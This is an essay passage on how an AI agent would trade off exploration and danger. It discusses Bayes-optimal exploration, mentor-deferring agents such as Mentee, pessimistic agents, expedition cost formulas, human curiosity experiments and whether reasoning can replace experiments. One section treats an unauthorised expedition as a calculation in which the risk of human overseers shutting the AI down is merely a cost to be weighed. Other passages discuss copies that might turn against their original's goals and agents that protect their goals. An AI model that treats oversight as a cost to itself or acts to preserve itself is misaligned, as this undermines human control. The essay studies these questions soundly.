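0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The agent should therefore explore early on. But now suppose it tests the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the lever will never pay rises from 1/2 to 102/103. Even if the remaining 1/103 were certain to bring perfect reward immediately, another test would be worth at most:

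102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't help, so the agent never tests the lever again. If the lever starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will miss half of the possible reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal, even though it made the best decision it could given its beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues work out this example only for a discount factor of 0.9. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, also considers a more patient agent. Suppose that after failing at step 100, the agent pulls the safe lever until step 1,000. The chance that the second lever has started paying by then is about 0.87 per cent. Not testing is worth 0.5. One more test is worth about 0.455 at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.504 at a factor of 0.999. The two options are equal at a factor of about 0.991.

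Greater patience makes exploration worthwhile again here, as it did in the game with two levers. But if the test at step 1,000 also fails, the chance that the lever will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 1,003, and no later test is worthwhile even with a discount factor of 0.999. In this example, if the lever never gives a reward, a Bayes-optimal agent with any fixed discount factor below 1 will test it only a finite number of times.

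Suppose, in the same calculation, that a test might also destroy the agent, leaving it with no reward forever. At a factor of 0.999, a single test at step 0 would be better than never testing if the chance of destruction was below about 20 per cent. At step 1,000, after the failure at step 100, the chance would have to be below about 0.8 per cent. The agent values its future as much as before, but it now considers a test much less likely to find anything good.

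### How the prior decides

The agent in this example started out fairly hopeful about the second lever. With different prior beliefs, the agent might never have tried that lever. Cohen remarks in the forum discussion that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so we can't say how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore unless we know its prior.

AIXI is most cautious under the dogmatic prior, which keeps it on a given course by making it expect zero reward forever if it leaves. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains that experience doesn't weaken this expectation, because an environment with this penalty produces the same observations the agent would otherwise expect until it leaves its course. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that this prior could keep AIXI pulling any lever whose average reward is above zero, however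 small.

In the argument about the red button, an untried action leads to heaven, whereas under the dogmatic prior it leads to hell. Both possibilities fit everything the agent has seen, so only its prior beliefs can determine how seriously to take each of them. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test for heaven however improbable it is. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the two possibilities by their probabilities, which works well only if those probabilities are sensible.

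One remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, then picks again. Even an agent with a dogmatic prior would sometimes pick an environment where leaving its course is safe, and would then leave it. But Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling among the weakly asymptotically optimal methods, so the destruction theorem applies to an agent that explores this way.

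*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, whatever the true chance is.

For example, suppose an AI thinks deep-sea diving is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1 per cent risk of destruction per dive. After surviving 500 dives, it will be more than 99 per cent sure that diving is safe. This reasoning is sound, because an AI facing the 1 per cent risk would survive that many dives less than one time in a hundred. But an AI that did face the risk and survived would be just as confident that diving is safe, and it would be wrong.

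The AI's growing confidence covers only the actions it takes. AIXI can go on believing that an action it has never tried is deadly. An agent of this kind could therefore become too relaxed about a familiar danger while still avoiding something harmless but unfamiliar.

These models usually treat death as zero reward forever, which is the worst possible outcome only because rewards are never negative. If they could be, an agent that expected its future rewards to total less than zero might prefer to die, and the danger of exploring would no longer deter it.

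### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In the forum discussion, Cohen argues that an agent shouldn't explore at all, because exploring isn't safe, and that a person or another trusted party should do it instead. The paper compares this with bringing up children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she could break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

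When asked why he didn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents, Cohen answered that they would also benefit from this kind of parenting. A Bayes-optimal agent errs less than an asymptotically optimal one, but its prior may still lead it to balance learning and safety badly.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee on this principle. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets its mentor choose. It explores only by deferring to the mentor, which could be a person or a program that people already trust.

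Mentee decides when to defer by calculating how much information it would expect to gain if the mentor took charge for one step, two steps, and so on. This includes information about the mentor's policy as well as the environment. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, if Mentee's planning horizon doesn't grow without limit, the probability that it defers to its mentor goes to zero, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't learn an infinite amount, as it eventually would if it kept deferring at some fixed rate because there was still something to learn. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen under the mentor's policy, so it would notice if its own policy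 were doing worse and change it.

The researchers tested a simplified version on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave 1 point three times out of four. Each square also had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap, where the agent would lose 30 points at every step forever. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent). Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of its steps. This sometimes reduced its reward, because the mentor would lead it away from a dispenser and Mentee needed time to get back.

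The experiment gave Mentee an unusually well-informed mentor. Nobody could map every hazard in an unexplored ocean trench, so a mentor there might lead Mentee into danger. Mentee also has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own. It never takes a risk in order to learn, but it may walk into a trap because it wrongly expects reward there.

Cohen and colleagues also considered letting the mentor watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which they think would be better if the mentor could always recognise the danger. But a mentor might not see that a long, complicated sequence of actions ends in disaster. The same mentor would probably never carry out such a sequence itself, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, so Mentee's exploration would be safe even if nobody understood the danger.

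### Assuming the worst

Mentee can still take a fatal risk for the sake of reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is more cautious about these risks too. It takes its possible models of the world, starting with the most probable, until together they cover a chosen share of its beliefs, such as 95 per cent. It then works out each plan's worst case across these models and follows the plan whose worst case is best.

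Suppose that staying in port is worth 0.5 under every model. Diving into a trench is worth 0.9 under a model with a 90 per cent probability, 0.2 under one with 8 per cent, and zero under one with 2 per cent. The dive is worth about 0.83 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent would dive. A 95 per cent pessimistic agent considers the first two models and finds that the dive might be worth only 0.2, so it stays in port. An 85 per cent pessimistic agent would consider only the most probable model and would dive.

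A very pessimistic agent might learn hardly anything on its own. So this agent also has a mentor, and is more likely to defer to it when acting as the mentor would might bring much more reward than the agent's own worst case. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the true environment until the event happens and gives no reward ever after. Until then, this model fits the evidence exactly as well as the truth does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers it and concludes that causing the event might be worth nothing. The agent does something else, or hands over to the mentor if every action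 looks that bad.

Let β be the share of its beliefs that the agent takes into account, and let *w* be the probability it first gave to the model in which the event ends all reward:

Probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / *w*

If *w* is 1 in 1,000, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires β to be 99.999 per cent. With a prior that covers every computable environment, *w* could be far smaller, and the agent would then have to be even more pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with better-informed beliefs.

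The designers don't have to describe, or even think of, the disaster they want to prevent, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. This makes the result attractive for unexplored places, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The result covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas the comparison with the mentor's performance holds only in the long run. But Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical to compute only with very simple models of the world, so developers could at best use an approximation, and the proofs might not apply to it.

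The agent can still learn to do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. The pessimistic agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But both actions are already familiar, and the agent is much less likely to make a discovery that requires doing something new.

A first descent into an ocean trench would be an event that has never happened before. The safety result applies equally to disasters and harmless discoveries, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first descent to its mentor. If the mentor never went, the agent probably wouldn't either, however much it could learn at the bottom.

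## How would its weighing of danger and cost differ from a human's?

A person and an AI could agree on how likely a first descent into an ocean trench is to end in disaster and still disagree about whether to go. They would have different things to lose, and whatever they found might be more useful to one than to the other.

### The price of an expedition

The earlier example of the two designs can keep these differences apart. An engineer can build design A, which is certain to yield 60, or design B, which is equally likely to yield 100 or 0. Knowing beforehand whether B works is worth 20. Suppose the engineer can find out only by sending an expedition, which costs 2. With probability *p*, the explorer never comes back. That costs a further *L*, and the findings disappear along with the explorer, so the engineer builds A. On average, the expedition brings:

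(1 − *p*) × 20 − 2 − *p* × *L*

The expedition is worthwhile if this is more than zero, which means:

*p* < 18 / (20 + *L*)

If the explorer is very hard to replace, so its loss counts for 1,000, the engineer should send it only when the risk is below about 1.8 per cent. If it is one of many cheap vehicles, so its loss counts for 5, the limit is 72 per cent.

Suppose the same question about design B comes up at 100 sites. One expedition can answer it for all of them, so the findings are worth 2,000 instead of 20. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

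| | Findings serve 1 site | Findings serve 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the explorer costs 1,000 | 1.8% | 67% |
| Losing the explorer costs 5 | 72% | 99.7% |

Either making the explorer replaceable (moving down the table) or giving its findings more uses (moving across) is enough to turn a very cautious policy into a bold one. Replaceability sets an AI apart from people more clearly than reusing knowledge does, because people have always reused what explorers brought back, such as charts that guided later ships.

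A replaceable explorer also allows further attempts. At a 50 per cent risk, one expedition with a cheap vehicle brings 5.5 on average, while an engineer who keeps sending vehicles until one returns gets an average of 11. The highest acceptable risk is still 72 per cent, because each new attempt has the same odds as the one before.

### Copies and backups

An AI might consider the loss of an explorer minor because it could copy itself. Bostrom argues that software agents able to switch bodies or make exact duplicates need not care much about preserving any particular body or copy. He thinks keeping their final goals unchanged would matter more to them. People may care more about survival, he writes, because it is usually one of their final goals.

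An AI with a backup would still lose something if it were destroyed. Suppose it leaves a copy of itself on shore and goes down in a submersible, which implodes. It loses the vehicle, the computers on board and everything it learned after making the copy. On a long expedition that can't send data home, the amount of knowledge it could lose grows every day.

How the AI weighs danger also depends heavily on what it wants. If it wants there to be more paperclips, it has no special reason to care which copy makes them, so the copy in the submersible could be as willing to go as the copy on shore is to send it. If each copy wants reward for itself, the copy in the submersible might weigh the danger much as a person would, because it gains nothing from reward that another copy collects later.

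Copies may also fail together, so a thousand of them protect much less against a shared mistake than against bad luck. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the hull's design has a flaw that destroys the vehicle on every descent, and that otherwise the vehicle always returns. The first expedition still brings 5.5 on average. But if the vehicle doesn't return, the engineer knows that every identical vehicle would implode too, and sending a second one would lose 7.

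### Shared learning

In the longer comment on Soares's post, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that curious behaviour appears only where it earns enough reward. Gwern's website has a nearly identical essay, *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*.

The essay compares a kitten with a robot cat. A kitten takes months to learn to control its body because nobody can copy a trained adult brain into it. The robot starts with a copy of a trained neural network and may need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its new body. Robot cats could also pool their raw experiences, whereas people can pass on only a little of what they know through language. For example, a diver's report may help other divers, but it can't give a beginner the diver's skill.

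Gwern argues that a population like this could explore without any of its members being curious. Gwern compares each copy to a closed-minded fanatic because it would act on a single hypothesis about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed. The shared model would then learn from the result, so the other copies would too.

This is Thompson sampling by a population. For example, an AI might think that a trench's ore is 70 per cent likely to be in the north, 20 per cent in the centre and 10 per cent in the south. It could send about 70 of its 100 vehicles north, 20 to the centre and 10 south, each searching as if the ore were certain to be in its area.

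Committing to a hypothesis helps most when testing it takes many steps. Suppose a vehicle can reach the ore only by turning left at ten forks in a row. A vehicle that turns at random will get there about once in 1,024 attempts, while one committed to that route will get there every time if it survives.

The method works less well if the population can't tell why a copy failed. When a vehicle goes silent near the bottom, the others learn that something went wrong, but they may not know whether the cause was the pressure, a collision or a broken transmitter. The method also requires that one copy's mistake can't destroy them all. If it could, the destruction theorem would apply to the population as it does to a single agent that explores by Thompson sampling.

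Gwern also suggests that a population might need to take few risks of its own. A large fleet would encounter many rare events during ordinary work, and it could learn from the enormous amount of video of people attempting idiotic stunts.

### No air and no return journey

A machine doesn't need oxygen, food or a cabin, but it does need power and protection from cold, pressure and radiation. It may save even more by not having to return. If a cheap vehicle can transmit its findings before it is destroyed, a one-way expedition to answer the question about design B leaves the engineer 13 ahead. With an explorer whose loss counts for 1,000, the same expedition leaves the engineer 982 behind.

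People have nevertheless accepted considerable danger in order to explore. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports that for the first two landings of Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, the threshold for the risk of losing the crew is about 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. Apollo astronauts faced odds of 1 in 10, and the actual risk on the space shuttle was 1 in 70. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Artemis figure is a standard for future flights while the shuttle figure describes past ones.

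In the expedition example, if losing the explorer counts as a loss of 1,000, a 1 in 30 risk makes sense only if the findings are worth more than about 37, and a 1 in 10 risk only if they are worth more than about 113. We can't use this calculation to work out how much the Apollo astronauts valued knowledge, because Apollo was also a contest with the Soviet Union, and some of the crew may have wanted the adventure.

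Sending people also makes an expedition harder to plan. NASA has no way of rescuing Artemis astronauts stranded on the Moon, according to Flying's *Watchdog*, an article on the same audit. The agency plans to fly the landers without a crew first, using a more replaceable explorer to gather information for a less replaceable one. This works only if the two flights are similar enough. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the auditors criticised NASA for departing from the "test like you fly" principle in these uncrewed flights.

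### A longer future

An AI might be able to use a discovery for much longer than any person could. If it expected to use the findings about design B for 100 times as long, and cared equally about every period, they would be worth 2,000, the same as when they serve 100 sites.

But if the explorer itself would otherwise have gone on working for 100 times as long, the value lost with it would rise too, from 1,000 to 100,000. The highest risk worth taking would then rise only from about 1.8 to about 2.0 per cent. A long future therefore makes an AI much more willing to take risks only if losing the submersible wouldn't end that future.

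The same reasoning makes an AI with a very large future extremely careful about anything that threatens all its copies at once. If it values that future at a billion and the findings at 2,000, it should accept at most about a 2 in a million chance of losing everything. It might sacrifice thousands of vehicles but still refuse an experiment that most people would call safe.

### What people will risk to find out

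People will sometimes accept pain to satisfy their curiosity, even when the knowledge is useless. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan tested this in four experiments, reported in *The Pandora Effect* (2016). In one, 54 students waited in a room with ten pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Coloured stickers showed half of the students which pens gave shocks, while the other half saw the same yellow sticker on every pen.

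According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students who didn't know which pens would shock them clicked about five on average. Students who knew clicked about one harmless pen and two live ones. If half of the uncertain pens were live, five clicks would give about 2.5 shocks, only slightly more than the two that the informed students chose to receive. So the experiment is better evidence that uncertainty attracts people than that it makes them accept much more pain. The students also had nothing else to do, so boredom may explain some of the clicking.

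*Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) describes another experiment, in which each student had ten pens of each kind. Students clicked the uncertain pens, which had yellow stickers, more often than the other two kinds combined. This makes boredom a less likely explanation, since a bored student could have got plenty of variety by alternating between pens with known effects.

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) measured how people weigh curiosity against a stated risk. They showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and asked how curious they were about the solutions. A wheel then showed the odds of a gamble. Participants who won might learn how the trick worked, while those who lost expected an electric shock at the end of the session. The chance of a shock ranged from 16.7 to 83.3 per cent.

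People gambled less often as the chance of a shock rose, but at any given chance they gambled more often when they were more curious. They had not eaten beforehand, and they made similar choices about food. In later experiments with 61 people in brain scanners, hunger for a particular food affected the choice more strongly than curiosity did.

To check whether curiosity had made the participants underestimate the danger, the researchers asked another 29 people to estimate their own chances before deciding. Those who were more curious about a trick didn't give noticeably different estimates, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by about 175 to 1. In the expedition formula, this would mean that curiosity increased the value of the findings and did not change *p*.

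These results are somewhat at odds with Hsee and Ruan's suggestion that curious people sometimes don't weigh costs and benefits at all. People may be more likely to weigh the odds when a wheel displays them than when they face a pile of pens that all look the same. In an online experiment, Hsee and Ruan found that people uncovered fewer pictures of unpleasant insects, and felt happier afterwards, if they first had to predict how they would feel. An AI that calculated the value of information would make a similar prediction each time it decided whether to explore.

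*The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama) reviews further evidence that people will pay for information they can't use. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) notes that people even want to know how an option they rejected would have turned out, although the answer may only bring regret.

Other animals also explore despite pain. Nagel (2023) writes in *Natural curiosity* that rats will cross a floor that gives painful shocks to reach new areas, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. She argues that curiosity helps animals learn faster than they would from hunger, thirst and other needs alone. In one experiment, a noisy remote-controlled car chased rats around an arena with a hidden way out. Only those that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore escaped within three minutes.

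This suggests that risking or sacrificing too much for a single fact can be part of a sensible strategy for an animal that has a short life and cannot calculate what the fact will be worth. An AI that could calculate this well, or inherit what other copies had learned, would need the strategy less.

### Fear and thrill

Fear makes danger seem worse to a person than its practical consequences alone would, while thrill can make it attractive. Neither is needed to weigh a risk. Soares allows in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI might have something like emotions, but notes that they might not be connected to its motives the way human emotions are.

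An AI without fear could accept a mission that a person would find unbearable, but it could also turn down a dangerous but exciting one without regret, so lacking fear wouldn't necessarily make it reckless. However, fear can act as a crude safeguard when someone misjudges a risk. A diver who has underestimated the danger may still turn back at a strange noise, whereas a fearless AI would need some other way to notice its mistake.

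People may take risks for the thrill less often than we might expect, at least with electric shocks. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes experiments in which people left with their own thoughts could give themselves four types of shock. A large majority of those who used the device tried all four. A clear preference for the strongest would have suggested thrill-seeking, but there was none. Many said they were curious, for example about how two of the shocks differed.

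### Declining free information

Agents with the same beliefs and the same things to lose may still differ in their attitude to risk. Someone might prefer a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $10 because the second $5 would be less useful than the first. Expected utility theory allows for this by assigning less utility to the second $5. Good's theorem still applies to such a person, so they never have a reason to refuse free information.

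The philosopher Lara Buchak defends another kind of caution, in which an agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes themselves. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in turn:

Risk-weighted value = worst outcome + Σ *r*(chance of doing at least this well) × improvement

The function *r* describes the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement is weighted as 25 per cent. The agent then values a gamble at the average it would get if it played twice and kept the worse result.

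In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak shows that gathering more evidence before a decision is sometimes not the rational way to pursue one's goals. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), Campbell-Moore and Salow illustrate this with a choice between two lotteries, where the agent holds one of 100 tickets but doesn't know which.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
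|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that maximised expected money would take the risky lottery, which pays $1,090 on average. An agent with *r*(*x*) = *x*² would value the lottery at about $990 and take the safe $1,000 instead.

Suppose someone offers to tell the cautious agent, for free, whether its ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the agent will value the risky lottery at about $1,653 and switch to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000 and the choice doesn't matter. Accepting the information therefore has the same result as choosing the risky lottery, which the agent currently considers worse, so it would prefer to decline the offer.

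The agent wants to avoid being misled by evidence. If it holds ticket 1, true information will lead it to give up $1,000 and get nothing in return. It is ten times as likely to hold a ticket for which the information brings an extra $1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore seek the information, but this one would not.

A cautious agent would still accept some free tests. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², the engineer with two designs would value a safe and perfect test at 10, half its ordinary value. But caution greatly reduces the risk the agent would take to get the answer. By the same formula, the highest acceptable risk for one site falls from 72 to about 32 per cent with a cheap vehicle, and from 1.8 to about 0.4 per cent with an explorer valued at 1,000.

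The refusal depends on the agent being unable to commit to a choice in advance. If it could choose the safe lottery now and stick to that choice, knowing about the ticket would neither harm nor help it. An AI that could control its later choices might therefore avoid less evidence than a person with the same attitude to risk.

Buchak suggested that an agent might still have a duty to gather evidence for the sake of accurate beliefs, even when this didn't serve its other goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that there is no such duty either if the kind of caution she describes is rational. An AI whose only goal was accurate beliefs could then have a reason to avoid evidence that might make them less accurate. They leave open whether this caution is rational, though many people's choices between lotteries fit it better than they fit expected utility theory.

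Nobody knows which attitude a highly capable AI would have. Even a cautious one might act boldly if it had a large fleet. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², it would refuse a single expedition that carried a 50 per cent risk of losing a cheap vehicle. But if it could send 1,000 such expeditions to answer 1,000 separate questions, and the losses were independent, the total gain would probably be close to 5,500, so it would accept them all as a package. A person risking their own life can't spread the risk across many attempts.

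### Reasons for greater caution

An AI may be able to copy its software cheaply but not its submersible. If it has one vehicle and no factory, it is closer to the top row of the expedition table than the bottom. NASA has been very cautious with a machine that carries no crew. Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that the high stakes of VIPER, a robotic Moon rover, led to increasingly risk-averse practices. These practices raised costs and caused further delays, and NASA dropped the mission for about a year.

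A place or specimen may be irreplaceable even if the explorer isn't. Campbell-Moore and Salow mention a quick test that would destroy the only sample, preventing a more conclusive test later. An AI with a million expendable probes would still have a reason to keep them out of a lake that the first probe might contaminate.

Copies that survive can also become dangerous if their goals change. Bostrom expects an agent to protect its final goals from change, but he also describes reasons it might alter them, such as saving storage by discarding a part it expects to use very rarely. A small probe far from home could have this reason, and damage or new experiences might also change its goals. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of turning against the original's goals, there would be nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one would. Sending more copies increases this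 danger, even though it makes the loss of any one copy less important.

Other agents could react to the expedition too. Bostrom says the possibility of powerful rivals complicates a superintelligence's reasons in ways we don't yet fully understand. The AI would have a reason to hurry, because a rival might reach the discovery first, but also a reason to stay hidden or stay at home, because the rival might learn from the expedition what the AI can do and where its equipment is.

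Human overseers could respond to an unauthorised expedition by restricting the AI or shutting it down. Suppose the AI could send a cheap vehicle to answer the question about design B, with a 30 per cent chance of losing it, and the expedition is worth 10.5 on average. If the AI would lose 1,000 by being shut down, a chance of just over 1 per cent that this would happen is enough to make the expedition a bad choice. The AI might therefore have a strong reason to ask permission before launching the submersible, even if it didn't mind losing it.

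## How much could it learn without new observations?

An AI that didn't want to lose a submersible or alarm its overseers could first try to answer its question by reasoning from what it already knows, searching old records or running a simulation. In the expedition example, knowing whether design B works is worth 20, and an engineer with a cheap vehicle should accept up to a 72 per cent risk of losing it to find out. Suppose the engineer first runs a free simulation that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether B works or fails. If the simulation predicts failure, an expedition would improve the expected result by only 2, which just covers its cost when the vehicle comes back, so no risk of losing the vehicle is worth taking. If the simulation predicts success, an expedition would add 3, and the highest risk worth taking is 12.5 per cent.

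Good reasoning can therefore remove most of the need to explore. How much it removes depends on why the AI doesn't know the answer. The AI may not know the laws that govern what it is studying, it may know them but be unable to compute what follows from them, or it may lack a fact about a particular place or person.

### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people use only a tiny part of the information in their data. He tells a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second. Over about seven weeks they deliver some four million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. A second grid arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

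The people of this world work out that each grid is a picture of objects in an unfamiliar five-dimensional space, like one frame of a film. By the third grid, they have a fairly good theory of how the objects move.

The recipients of the message can't experiment on the senders' universe, but they can still test their theories. They show only the first 32 rows of a grid to bright students who have never seen the message, then check how well the students' models predict the other 224. An AI could do the same with old records by withholding part of the data from a copy of itself. It could then use an archive to test new ideas as well as to look up facts.

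Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He claims only that it would be considering the theory, and that it might think Newton's more likely. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues that three frames wouldn't be enough to deduce either theory.

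Both could be right, because thinking of a theory is different from having good evidence for it. Over a fall of a few centimetres, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by less than the width of an atom, a difference no ordinary webcam could detect. The AI would have to choose between the theories using its prior beliefs or look for evidence elsewhere. Astronomers had such evidence in the orbit of Mercury, which differs slightly from Newton's prediction.

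Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, each new bit can rule out no more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks people learn far less from data than this limit allows.

In practice, an AI could read about general relativity in a textbook. A law that nobody has discovered is a harder case. If two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has measured, more thought might show that one of them contradicts itself or is needlessly complicated. Otherwise, somebody has to measure something new to choose between them. A more capable AI might need more experiments, because it would think of more theories that fit the existing data.

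The AI might also need new data even to think of the right theory. Genewein and colleagues point out that present systems learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They suggest that overcoming this might require a shift to interactive learning.

### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They concede that a civilisation of minds that thought a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily develop technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip only to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries would still take an hour.

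But they expect experiments to slow an AI down much less than this comparison suggests, because thinking could reduce the time it spends on them. It might work out the answer from earlier observations, find a quicker test, or run many quick but unreliable tests at once. It could also combine several experiments into one whose results are very hard to interpret, if interpreting them takes less time than running the experiments separately.

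People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Software engineers try things constantly because they lose little when an attempt fails. Engineers who build space probes spend far longer getting the design right, fit in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

Sometimes an AI could skip the test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS satellites originally carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without it. An AI unsure which of ten theories was right might build a device that would work under all of them, if that was easier than finding out.

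An AISafety.info answer, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, adds that an AI could compare many possible routes to a technology and choose the one that requires the fewest experiments, even if people would have chosen another. We might therefore expect an AI to collect deep-sea samples for a certain medicine, when it might instead find a way to make the medicine from chemicals laboratories already have.

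### Is an untested theory knowledge?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before it was tested on new data, because it explained Mercury's orbit. The test came during the solar eclipse of May 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun's gravity bent starlight. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for people who might otherwise fit their theories to results they already know.

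By contrast, Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. Luuk's example is the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

To an agent deciding what to do, though, confirmation matters mainly if it could change the decision. If the engineer is already 99 per cent sure that design B works, a perfect test is worth only 0.6, and the engineer may reasonably build B without it. An AI could likewise act on a strong theory for decades without claiming to know that it is true.

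An AI reasoning without new observations might be too confident in its conclusions. Looking only at successes such as general relativity and the prediction of the Higgs boson makes theory seem more reliable than it is. In the 1970s, physicists also had an elegant theory that implied protons decay, but experiments in the 1980s ruled out its simplest version. An AI could estimate how often theories of a certain kind turn out to be right, but only from the results of past experiments.

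### A perfect guesser

Luuk also built a computer model to find out how much intelligence speeds up discovery. A simulated agent chooses hypotheses to test, and some hypotheses become available only after it has confirmed others. Each test takes a fixed time. The agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking one at random. If *r* is the share of available hypotheses that are useful, then:

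Chance of picking a useful hypothesis = β + (1 − β) × *r*

Luuk compared a "superintelligent" agent (β = 0.9) with a "regular" one (β = 0.1). If half of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent makes useful choices about 1.7 times as often as the regular one. If one in a hundred is useful, it does so about 8.3 times as often. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but the ratio can never exceed 9.

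Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis had to wait for its tests. It needed 9.4 units of time to discover everything it could when each test took one unit, as it might on a computer. When each test took 100 units, as it might in a laboratory, it needed 902 units, about as long as nine tests take.

The maximum speed-up of 9 comes from the values Luuk chose for β. If the weaker agent's β is 0.009, the maximum is 100. Because the model assumes that every discovery requires a test and that each test takes a fixed time, we can't use it to estimate how far an AI could avoid or shorten tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

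Luuk's historical argument has a similar weakness. Luuk observes that Archimedes was one of the greatest mathematicians, but he didn't discover relativity or prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because he lacked the knowledge that later generations built up. Some of that knowledge did come from observation, such as detailed records of the planets. But algebra and calculus came mostly from thought, and proving Fermat's Last Theorem required no experiments. An AI that could do two thousand years of mathematics in a month could develop the mathematics Archimedes lacked.

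### Laboratories run by AI

AI systems have already made discoveries by reasoning and computation alone. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. An AI can also check a software flaw by running the program, and both kinds of check can be done inside a data centre.

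Their list also includes a system in which AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and the proposals compete. A winning proposal may still fail in patients. To find out, somebody has to test the drug on cells, then usually on animals, and finally on people.

An AI that ran its own laboratory could do some of this faster. Robots could work through the night and start a new test as soon as the last one finished. But they couldn't make cells grow faster. They also couldn't find out in a week whether a drug causes harm after ten years, unless the AI discovered an early sign of that harm. Luuk notes that making a new drug takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

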